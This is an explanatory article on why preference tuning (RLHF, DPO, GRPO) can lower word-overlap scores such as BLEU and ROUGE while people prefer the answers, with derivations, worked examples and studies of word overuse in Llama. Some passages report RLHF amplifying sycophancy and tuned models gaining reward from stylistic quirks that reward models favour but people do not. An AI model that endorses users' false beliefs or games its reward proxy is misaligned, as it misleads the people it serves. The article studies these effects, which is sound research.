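# Why RLHF can lower textual overlap with reference answers while making responses more human-aligned

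## Preference tuning, reference answers and word-overlap scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. It usually comes late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate example answers. Developers use it because a good answer is often easier to recognise than to define.

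As a cheap way to estimate how well a model writes, researchers have often counted the words or word sequences that its output shares with a reference answer, a text that a person wrote for the same task. The best-known of these overlap scores are BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries. After a model is tuned on human preferences, its output sometimes shares fewer words with the reference answers than before, even though people like its answers more.

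### Training on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers, token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a request $x$ and an example answer $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's next token after seeing the request and the example so far. Only the exact token in the example counts. Suppose the example has "closed" at some point. A model that leans towards "shut" pays the same price as one that leans equally strongly towards "open". Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raised this objection: the loss does not separate serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between synonyms. It also trains the model to imitate the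 poor examples along with the good ones.

SFT therefore pushes a model towards the phrasing of whoever wrote the examples. When the examples and the reference answers come from the same source, this should tend to raise overlap.

### Training on comparisons

Some researchers had earlier trained models on whole answers with BLEU or a similar score as the reward. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe RLHF as replacing such proxies with learned human preferences. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT teaches a specific response one token at a time, while RLHF works on the whole response and teaches what a better one looks like.

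RLHF has three steps and starts from a model that has already been through SFT. In the first step, people compare answers. In Stiennon and colleagues' work on Reddit posts, labellers saw a post with two summaries and chose the better one. The summaries came from several versions of the model, from simpler systems and from the people who had written the posts. The human-written reference summary, which had been the target in SFT, was now one of the candidates being compared.

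The next step fits a reward model, a model that predicts how much people would like an answer. It is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If $y_w$ is the answer that the person chose and $y_l$ the one that lost, the loss for that comparison is

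$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training reduces the loss by moving the chosen answer's score above the other's. The formula does not include similarity to a reference answer.

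In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the model can move in one update. Because the reward model is only an approximation, developers subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability distributions:

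$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before preference tuning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If tuning makes an answer ten times as likely, the penalty lowers its reward by about $2.3\beta$ points. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs near those the reward model learned to judge. The penalty also affects overlap, because the starting model learned its phrasing from example answers. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the tuned model stays to that phrasing.

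Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to the problem above: the best tuned model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that all probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the request. The extra term cancels when one subtracts one answer's reward from another's, and what remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

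$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The pairs can come from a fixed dataset, so the model does not need to generate new answers during training.

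Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has the model write new answers and scores them, as PPO does, but drops the value model, a second large network that PPO uses to predict how well an answer will score. The model writes a group of answers to each request, and training uses each answer's standing within the group, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, where $r_i$ is the answer's reward. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 3 and 3, their standings are −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the update favours the last two. GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. Some later work omits the penalty, including *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematical problems with tools and leaves it out to encourage exploration. GRPO does not depend on where the rewards come from. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues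 (2025) ran it with a reward model and also with BLEU as the reward.

### How overlap scores count

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed their score in 2002 on the principle that a machine translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one. BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. Its basic quantity is precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference answer. Plain precision is easy to fool. An output consisting of "the" seven times would be perfect against "The cat is on the mat", since every word in it occurs there. BLEU therefore clips each n-gram's count at the number of times it occurs in the reference, which brings that output down to 2/7. The clipped precision is

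$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in output},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference}\big)}{\sum_g \text{count of } g \text{ in output}}$$

with the sum running over the output's distinct n-grams $g$. Where there are several references, the clipping limit is the highest count in any one of them. Very short outputs could still get high precision, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty, BP. For an output of $c$ words and a reference of $\ell$ words,

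$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & c > \ell \\ e^{1-\ell/c} & c \le \ell \end{cases}$$

An output half as long as the reference keeps only 37% of its score.

Papineni and colleagues acknowledged that a sentence has many good translations, and that a system which writes "East Asian economy" loses heavily if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They argued that such mismatches cancel out over a whole test corpus, because every system is scored against the same references and the references come from translators with different styles. In their own test, BLEU ranked three machine systems and two human translators in the same order as human judges did, although the better human translator scored only 0.26 out of 1 against two references. But the mismatches cancel out only if no system departs from the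 references' wording more than its rivals do for reasons unrelated to quality, and preference tuning could plausibly violate that condition.

Lin, in *ROUGE*, adapted the idea to summaries in 2004. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 shared pairs of consecutive words, clipped in the same way. With $m$ n-grams in common,

$$P = \frac{m}{\text{n-grams in output}}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{\text{n-grams in reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

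$P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, the share of the reference that the output recovers. Lin defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall, but later papers often report $F_1$, which balances precision and recall. ROUGE-L replaces $m$ with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps, and divides by the number of words. In Lin's example, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have equal ROUGE-2 scores against the reference "police killed the gunman", but their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5.

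A third score, chrF, counts runs of characters, so that "cancel" earns partial credit against "cancelled". It averages precision and recall over runs of one to six characters and combines the averages as

$$\text{chrF} = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{PR}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 2$$

where $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty; a value of 2 gives recall twice the weight of precision. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, added single words and word pairs to the count. Popović also found that scores based on words alone were often too low for translations that people rated highly, and that character counts had less of this problem. That is early evidence, from before RLHF reached language models, that word overlap can be least reliable among the better outputs.

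### Two sentences scored by hand

Suppose the reference answer is "the shop is closed on monday". Candidate A is "the shop is closed on sunday", and candidate B is "on monday the store will be shut". B is a good paraphrase, but a customer who believed A might come on Monday and find the shop closed.

A shares five of its six words with the reference, four of its five word pairs, three of its four triples and two of its three four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 1/3, and its fourth root is 0.76. The brevity penalty is 1 because the lengths are equal, so A's BLEU score is also 0.76. B shares three of its seven words with the reference: "on", "monday" and "the". Its unigram precision is 3/7 and its recall is 3/6, so its $F_1$ is 0.46. The only matching word pair is "on monday", which is also the longest common subsequence, because "the" comes before it in one sentence and after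 it in the other.

| Score | A: "the shop is closed on sunday" | B: "on monday the store will be shut" |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.76 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 ($F_1$) | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| ROUGE-2 ($F_1$) | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-L ($F_1$) | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| chrF (ignoring spaces) | 0.78 | 0.39 |

Every score ranks the false sentence, A, above B. B's BLEU score of zero is partly an artefact, because B shares no three-word sequence with the reference and BLEU multiplies its precisions for each sequence length, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, where this rarely happens, and Chang and colleagues smooth the counts to avoid it. But BLEU computed only on single words and word pairs would still give A 0.82 and B 0.27.

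### What "more human-aligned" can mean

Experiments on preference tuning measure success in several ways that are not interchangeable. The simplest measure is the human win rate, the share of comparisons a system wins when people choose between its output and either another output or the reference answer. Human ratings can also show which qualities improved. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, had labellers score summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Both measures record human judgements directly, but they are noisy; even the researchers on that project agreed with one another in only 73% of comparisons.

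A reward-model score predicts what people would prefer. RLHF trains the language model to raise that score, so a higher score afterwards is weak evidence that readers prefer the new answers. Reward models also have biases. *Not X, but When* (2026) compared Mandarin answers containing the stock phrasing "not X, but Y" with versions reordered as "Y, not X". Three reward models favoured the original order in 68% to 77% of untied comparisons, even where correcting X was optional. A language model tuned on one of them could gain reward by using the phrase more often, whether or not readers like it.

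Many recent experiments instead use a model judge, a large language model that compares two answers and picks the better one. This is cheap enough to allow thousands of comparisons. But *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) notes that the verdicts can change with the prompt, the choice of judge and the criteria. Like a reward model's scores, these verdicts are indirect evidence, and their value depends on how well researchers have checked them against human judgments.

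None of these measures tests whether an answer sounds human. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, took AI-generated answers, rewrote their over-explained passages by machine, and compared the results with real answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. The rewritten AI answers won 67.4% of human preference judgements, although people more often identified the real answers as human-written. People can evidently prefer text that resembles human writing less, while an overlap score measures only resemblance to one particular piece of human writing.

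### The claim in two parts

The claim to be tested is that preference tuning moves a model's wording away from reference answers, and that better answers therefore get lower overlap scores.

A fall in overlap after tuning supports only the first part. The fall could come from harmless rewording, as in candidate B, but also from missing content, errors or a change in length. The second part requires evidence from human judgments that the lower-scoring answers are better, and some reason to think that rewording accounts for the lost overlap. The first part could also be false. People may prefer answers that contain the facts in the reference, and a model that learns to supply those facts may use more of the reference's words.

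## Why a higher reward can mean a lower or a higher overlap

Tuning with a KL penalty changes how often a model gives each of the answers it could already give. Average overlap falls if the answers that gain probability tend to share fewer words with the reference answer, and rises if they tend to share more. The direction depends on the reward, the reference answer and how good the starting model was, so the training objective alone doesn't determine it.

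### The tuned model as a reweighted starting model

Fix one request, so that $x$ can drop out of the notation. Averaged over the answers that a model $\pi$ writes, the penalised reward is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so both terms fit inside one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

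The numerator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$ the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every model. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this solution. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that, by the last line, any other model falls short of the optimum by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

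A one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$. But *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) stresses that high-reward answers gain probability only relative to their probability under the starting model. An excellent answer that the starting model writes once in a million attempts will usually stay rare.

### The covariance condition

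Let $m(y)$ be an answer's overlap with the reference answer and $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$ its weight. Write $\mathbb{E}_0$ for an average over the starting model's answers and $\mathbb{E}_*$ for an average over the tuned model's. The tuned model's expected overlap is $\mathbb{E}_0[m w]/\mathbb{E}_0[w]$, since $Z$ is just $\mathbb{E}_0[w]$. Subtracting the starting model's expected overlap gives

$$\mathbb{E}_*[m] - \mathbb{E}_0[m] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[m w] - \mathbb{E}_0[m]\,\mathbb{E}_0[w]}{\mathbb{E}_0[w]} = \frac{\text{Cov}_0(m, w)}{\mathbb{E}_0[w]}$$

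The denominator is always positive, so overlap rises when the covariance is positive and falls when it is negative. The covariance is negative only if, among the answers the starting model would write, those with higher rewards, and so higher weights, tend to overlap less with the reference.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved this identity for any bounded numerical property of an answer. They applied it to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They did not apply it to word overlap, but the theorem covers overlap scores because they are bounded. They also tested whether average rewards predict the direction of change. For each prompt containing a false belief, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored all of them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40%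 of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then sampled several answers from a different model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

The same formula applies to human approval. If $q(y)$ measures how much people like an answer, tuning changes average approval by $\text{Cov}_0(q, w)/\mathbb{E}_0[w]$. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) uses the formula this way for the gain in a true reward when a different reward is used to steer the model. Tuning therefore raises approval while lowering overlap only if the weight covaries positively with approval and negatively with overlap. If the reward model is a poor guide to people's judgements, both covariances can be negative, and tuning then lowers both approval and overlap.

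One can estimate the covariance between reward and overlap without tuning a model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates a tuned model by drawing 8,192 answers to each prompt from the starting model and weighting them by their exponentiated rewards. It then averages a second, trusted reward using those weights. Averaging overlap scores instead would predict how much tuning should raise or lower overlap.

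### The same reward with two starting models

In this example with invented numbers, $\beta = 1$ and the starting model has three possible answers to a request. One nearly copies the reference, another rewords part of it, and the third rewords it freely and is the best of the three. A second, weaker starting model gives an off-topic answer 40% of the time and otherwise chooses among the same three answers in the same proportions.

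| Answer | Overlap | Reward | Weight | Stronger start: probability before and after | Weaker start: probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.18 | 0.30 → 0.18 |
| Partly reworded | 0.35 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.18 → 0.29 |
| Freely reworded | 0.30 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.20 → 0.53 | 0.12 → 0.52 |
| Off-topic | 0.05 | −3 | 0.05 | – | 0.40 → 0.01 |
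| **Expected overlap** | | | | **0.415 → 0.350** | **0.269 → 0.347** |

For the stronger model, $\mathbb{E}_0[w]$ is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.2 \times 7.39 = 2.79$ and the covariance is −0.180, so overlap falls by 0.065. For the weaker model, it rises by 0.078. The reward for the first three answers is the same in both cases and the two tuned models are almost identical, so the cases differ only in their starting points.

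The covariance for the weaker model has two parts. Among the three on-topic answers, more reworded answers still get higher rewards, which contributes −0.064. Moving probability away from the off-topic answer contributes +0.142. With these numbers, the two effects cancel when the starting model goes off topic about 18% of the time. Overlap falls if it goes off topic less often than that and rises if it does so more often. This may be why reinforcement learning has raised overlap in some translation systems that started out weak.

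The strength of the penalty matters too. As $\beta$ shrinks from a very large value, the weaker model's expected overlap rises from 0.269 to a peak of about 0.355 near $\beta = 1.5$. It then falls to 0.347 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.315 at $\beta = 0.5$, and approaches 0.30, the overlap of the best answer, as $\beta$ approaches 0. Light tuning mostly lowers the probability of the off-topic answer. Once that answer is nearly gone, further tuning mostly shifts probability from the near-copy to the rewording. Comparing the starting model with a tuned one would therefore show a rise in overlap, but comparing light with heavy tuning could show a fall.

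Strong tuning can even move overlap in the opposite direction from the one suggested by the correlation between reward and overlap in the starting model. An example from Shapira and colleagues, adapted here to overlap, shows how. Suppose every high-overlap answer earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten low-overlap answers earn 0 and the tenth earns 5, for an average of 0.5. With weak tuning ($\beta = 10$), high-overlap answers have the larger average weight, 1.11 against 1.06, and overlap rises. With strong tuning ($\beta = 1$), the rare answers that earn 5 raise the average weight of low-overlap answers to 15.7, against 2.7 for high-overlap answers, and overlap falls. So the ordinary correlation between reward and overlap reliably predicts the direction only when tuning is weak.

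Direct evidence on the penalty's effect is limited. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) found that raising $\beta$ in RLHF for summarisation marginally improved ROUGE-L, as one would expect if the higher-reward summaries overlapped less with the references.

### Where the derivation can fail

The derivation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for a fixed reward, a fixed $\beta$ and a fixed starting model. Real training stops before that point, and a neural network cannot adjust each answer's probability separately. A behavior that is rewarded on one kind of request may therefore spread to others where it earns no reward, and change the wording of those answers too.

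Developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Others train in rounds, using each round's result as the starting model for the next. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that the updates then add up until the estimated reward dominates the final model, even if no single round moves it far. By the formula, if the reward stays the same, four rounds at $\beta = 1$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.25$.

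The formula can also mispredict the change in overlap because of how researchers measure it. It describes the average over sampled answers, but many experiments score only the model's most likely answer. With the stronger starting model above, that answer switches from the near-copy to the free rewording, so measured overlap would drop from 0.50 to 0.30, about three times the fall in the average. The formula also holds only approximately for BLEU, which pools its counts over a whole test set instead of averaging per-answer scores.

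Across many requests, the overall change is the average of the changes for each request. A researcher testing the condition should therefore compare rewards and overlaps among answers to the same request. Pooling all the answers could mislead, because short factual questions might produce both high rewards and high overlap, regardless of how the two are related within each question. Rewards are also not comparable across requests, since adding a constant to every reward for one request leaves the optimum unchanged.

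### How length alone changes the score

Take a reference answer of 25 words. An answer of 25 words that shares 10 of them has precision 0.40, recall 0.40 and $F_1$ 0.40. Now suppose tuning produces a 40-word answer that shares 12 words. It recovers more of the reference, so recall rises to 0.48. Precision drops to 0.30, and $F_1$ drops with it:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 12}{40 + 25} \approx 0.37$$

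The extra 15 words would have needed three new matches instead of two to keep $F_1$ at 0.40. More generally, added words raise $F_1$ only if the fraction that match is more than half the current $F_1$. This is hard to achieve when an answer adds background or examples that the reference doesn't include.

In this example, the choice of score can determine whether measured overlap rises or falls. ROUGE recall would rise from 0.40 to 0.48. Combining the same precision and recall with chrF's weights, which favour recall, would also produce a rise, to 0.43. BLEU has no recall term, and its brevity penalty doesn't apply once an answer is longer than the reference, so the extra words only lower its precision. But if the starting model's answers were shorter than the references, some lengthening could raise BLEU by reducing the brevity penalty.

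These lengths are realistic. After Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tuned a summariser on human comparisons in *SLiC-HF*, its average summary grew from 23.6 to 37.5 words. The references averaged 27.1 words.

### Lower overlap with better and worse answers

In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that comes close to the mathematics above, although it involved no preference tuning. They kept an English-to-German translation model fixed and changed only the rule for choosing among its outputs. The usual rule, beam search, looks for a translation with high probability under the model. Their alternative drew 1,000 translations of each sentence and chose the one that agreed best with the rest according to BLEURT. BLEURT is a neural network trained on human ratings to compare a translation with a reference. They also tried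 two reference-free quality estimators, neural models that score a translation using only the source text. Professional translators rated the results from 0 to 6.

| Translator and selection rule | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, beam search | 34.3 | 4.47 |
| Larger model, BLEURT | 25.4 | 4.67 |
| Larger model, reference-free estimator (2020) | 20.1 | 4.05 |
| Larger model, reference-free estimator (2021) | 15.2 | 3.44 |
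| Smaller model, beam search | 32.2 | 4.31 |
| Smaller model, BLEURT | 21.8 | 3.55 |

Replacing beam search lowered BLEU every time but improved the translations only once. The reference-free estimators sometimes picked translations that had crucial errors or were unrelated to the source sentence.

A weak starting model leaves room for overlap to rise, as in the earlier example, but only if the reward reliably scores bad answers lower. The smaller model's result is consistent with this, because BLEURT selection did not reliably reject bad translations and was compared with beam search, which already avoids most of the bad translations that random sampling produces.

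### Four possible sources of a negative link

If overlap falls and people prefer the new answers, some feature of those answers must be making their wording differ more from the reference's. There are at least four possible explanations, and they predict different things.

One possible reason for lower overlap is that the reference answers are flawed. If a reference omits the main point, a reward that tracks quality will be higher for answers that depart from it. Zhao and colleagues note that reference summaries often come from web documents and may not be the best in quality or match the preferred style. They expected ROUGE to fall under human feedback because a model then has less incentive to resemble such texts. In the German-to-English half of the BLEURT experiment, raters found critical errors in a professional human translation and ranked it below all the machine versions. If flawed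 references are the cause, people should prefer the tuned answers to the references themselves, and overlap should fall mostly on the requests with the worst references. Scoring against corrected references should shrink the loss or reverse it.

The references may instead be good but use only one of many valid phrasings. In the English-to-German half, a second human translation scored 31.5 BLEU against the first, below beam search's 34.3, but professional translators gave the second human translation an error score of 0.39 and beam search 2.03. For multiple valid phrasings to lower overlap, the reward must also be higher for wording that happens not to appear in the references. If the reward is the same for two phrasings, exact tuning leaves their relative odds unchanged and the covariance is zero.

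In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) suggest that a better translation might overlap less with the reference because human translators often carry over the source language's word order and vocabulary. BLEU therefore favours systems that do the same. They had linguists paraphrase the references for an English-to-German test as heavily as possible. Raters judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the originals, but BLEU's ranking of 22 systems matched human rankings slightly better when it used the paraphrases, with a rank correlation of 0.91 instead of 0.88. Using several references at once did no better. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) compared two versions of one translation system, one tuned for BLEU on ordinary references and the other on paraphrases. The version tuned on paraphrases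 scored 5.2 points lower on ordinary BLEU, but its average human rating was 4.72, compared with 4.27 for the other version.

If valid rephrasing explains a fall in overlap after preference tuning, another competent person's answer should also score low. Ratings of accuracy and coverage should hold steady or improve after tuning. Scores that compare meaning should fall less than scores that count matching word sequences, and most of the drop should disappear when the references are paraphrased in a different style. Adding references by writers with the same habits as the original writers may not reduce the drop.

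Longer answers are the easiest cause to test. When *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) applied RLHF to LLaMA-3-8B, answers grew longer as rewards rose under a standard algorithm, but their length stayed stable under one that made more cautious updates. RLHF therefore commonly lengthens answers, but it doesn't have to. If longer answers explain the lost overlap, precision should fall while recall holds or rises, and the loss should mostly disappear among answers of similar length. The length-controlled human ratings of Reddit summaries can address the separate question of whether people still prefer the tuned answers at equal length.

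Finally, the reward may favour a style, such as a warmer tone, more hedging or a stock phrase, regardless of what the request needs. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, list verbosity, hedging and repeated phrases among the symptoms of RLHF models, and argue that reward models overvalue phrases that do not benefit the user. If this is the cause, the same words and constructions should become more frequent across unrelated requests, whatever the reference answers contain. Removing them should restore some overlap without changing how people rate the content. Human judgements are needed to tell whether readers also like the style. If they do, their overall preference for a response should fall when an editor removes the style. If only the reward model favours it, the reward should fall but human preference should not.

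## Word choice in Llama before and after preference training

To test whether tuning changes a model's wording, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, continue the same texts, then counted the words each used. The Base version had only been trained to predict text, while the Instruct version had also gone through SFT, DPO, and training for safety and tool use.

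### Continuing 9,853 abstracts

Juzek and Ward sampled 10,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, dropped those under 40 words and split each of the remaining 9,853 in half. They asked each model to continue the first half of an abstract and used the real second half as the human baseline. They then used GPT-4o to remove repetitive loops and stray comments from the continuations, which left 2.3 million words by Base and 2.2 million by Instruct.

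All the abstracts date from 2020, before researchers could write with ChatGPT. Later abstracts would have made a poor baseline. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* estimates that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of PubMed abstracts from 2024.

| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
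| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |

The largest percentages are the least reliable. A rate of 0.6 per million means one or two uses in everything Base wrote, so a single extra "nuanced" would have changed the percentage a lot. The evidence for "underscore" is stronger, because its count rose from about ten to more than 250. Some of the words have nothing to do with style. "Radar" is on the list because several abstracts were about radar, and Instruct stayed on that topic when Base did not. Staying on topic could bring a continuation closer to the abstract's real second half, at least until the model repeats the word too often.

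Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors had. These counts don't show how far Base was from the human rate. If Base used a word much too rarely, Instruct could exceed the human rate and still be closer to it than Base was.

Juzek and Ward also collected 32 words that earlier studies had identified as especially common in text from language models, such as "delve", "intricate" and "showcasing". Instruct used 28 of them more often than Base did.

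### Do people prefer the overused words?

If preference tuning caused the overuse, people comparing two texts should tend to choose the one with more of these words. To test this, Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords and had Llama Instruct write 500 new versions from each set. They kept versions of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained one of 21 words, such as "delve" and "realm", that readers might recognise as signs of AI writing, which left 8,710. They scored each version by adding up how much the use of its words had risen from Base to Instruct. They then made 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract. The two groups averaged 105 and 104 words, so length could hardly affect the choice.

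Juzek and Ward recruited the 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, because technology companies often hire labellers there. Each person saw 20 of the pairs, plus five items that checked attention and English. The researchers discarded about half the ratings, mostly because 158 people failed the attention checks. The remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of the overused words by 52.4% to 47.6%.

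The paper reports p < 0.01 for this difference, but that test treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. A regression in the paper that allows for differences between people and between pairs gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The regression's tiny p-value comes from testing against 0% rather than 50%. The preference may well be real, but the evidence is weaker than the main test suggests.

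"Nuanced", the word whose use had risen most, seems to have put readers off. People chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison. They suggest that the word may have stood out to readers, as "delve" had in earlier work. If so, the experiment can't show how labellers reacted to "nuanced" before it became a familiar sign of AI writing.

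### How a slight preference could become a habit

A preference of 52.4% can be enough to change how a model writes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a reward difference of $r = \log(0.524/0.476) \approx 0.096$. Tuning multiplies the odds of the preferred version by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $\beta$ can be small. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used 0.05 to tune a summariser. That value would multiply the odds by $e^{0.096/0.05} \approx 6.8$. If the starting model wrote the preferred version half the time, the tuned model would write it 87% of the time.

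This is still much smaller than the 84-fold rise in "nuanced". Either Llama's labellers liked the word much more than Juzek and Ward's recruits did, or something else contributed.

One possible contributor is a reward model that exaggerates what people like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many public reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The study then used a language model to rewrite answers with more of one feature, such as jargon, length or vagueness, changing as little else as possible. Averaged over five features, more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but at −0.12 with people's. The reward models had apparently turned slight tendencies in their training data into strong preferences that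 people did not share.

Such preferences don't always show up in the tuned model's writing, though. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that both human raters and open reward models favour answers containing "rather than". They also had the open model Tülu 3 8B write research papers from titles and abstracts, using the checkpoints its developers released after each training stage. The phrase was rare at every stage, and no more common in the final model than after SFT.

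### Grammar and phrasing in other kinds of writing

Llama's change in wording extends beyond biomedical abstracts. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave language models about the first 500 words of thousands of texts, including news, fiction, blogs and transcribed speech, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared the output with the real continuations on 66 features, most of them grammatical. Llama 3 Base models used these features at rates close to the human ones, while the Instruct versions differed much more. The tuned models in the study, which included GPT-4o, used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as people did. They used nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 1.5 to 2 times as often.

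The Base models were close to human rates, so this is better evidence that further training moves Llama away from human text than the 813 words are. The 70-billion-parameter models had largely the same stylistic quirks as the 8-billion-parameter ones. The larger Instruct model used "unease" 63 times as often as people did and "palpable" 47 times as often, even though it was prompted to match the original's style.

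Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, used a measure closer to an overlap score. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a huge collection of text from before 2023, then averaged the lengths of these runs. In abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news, human continuations had the highest average, followed by those from base models and then those from fully trained models. The researchers kept only model continuations within 20% of the human one's length, so longer answers cannot explain much of the gap.

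However, the collection is so large that a phrase counts if almost anyone has used it. A text can be full of common human phrases but share few of them with a particular reference answer. It can also have odd phrasing and still reproduce that answer's key terms.

### Changes at SFT and at preference tuning

The three comparisons of base and fully trained models cannot separate the effects of SFT and preference tuning, because the fully trained models had been through both. Juzek and Ward thought preference tuning was the more likely cause of overused words, partly because no one had shown that SFT causes them. Researchers have since compared checkpoints saved between the two stages and found that SFT changes wording a great deal.

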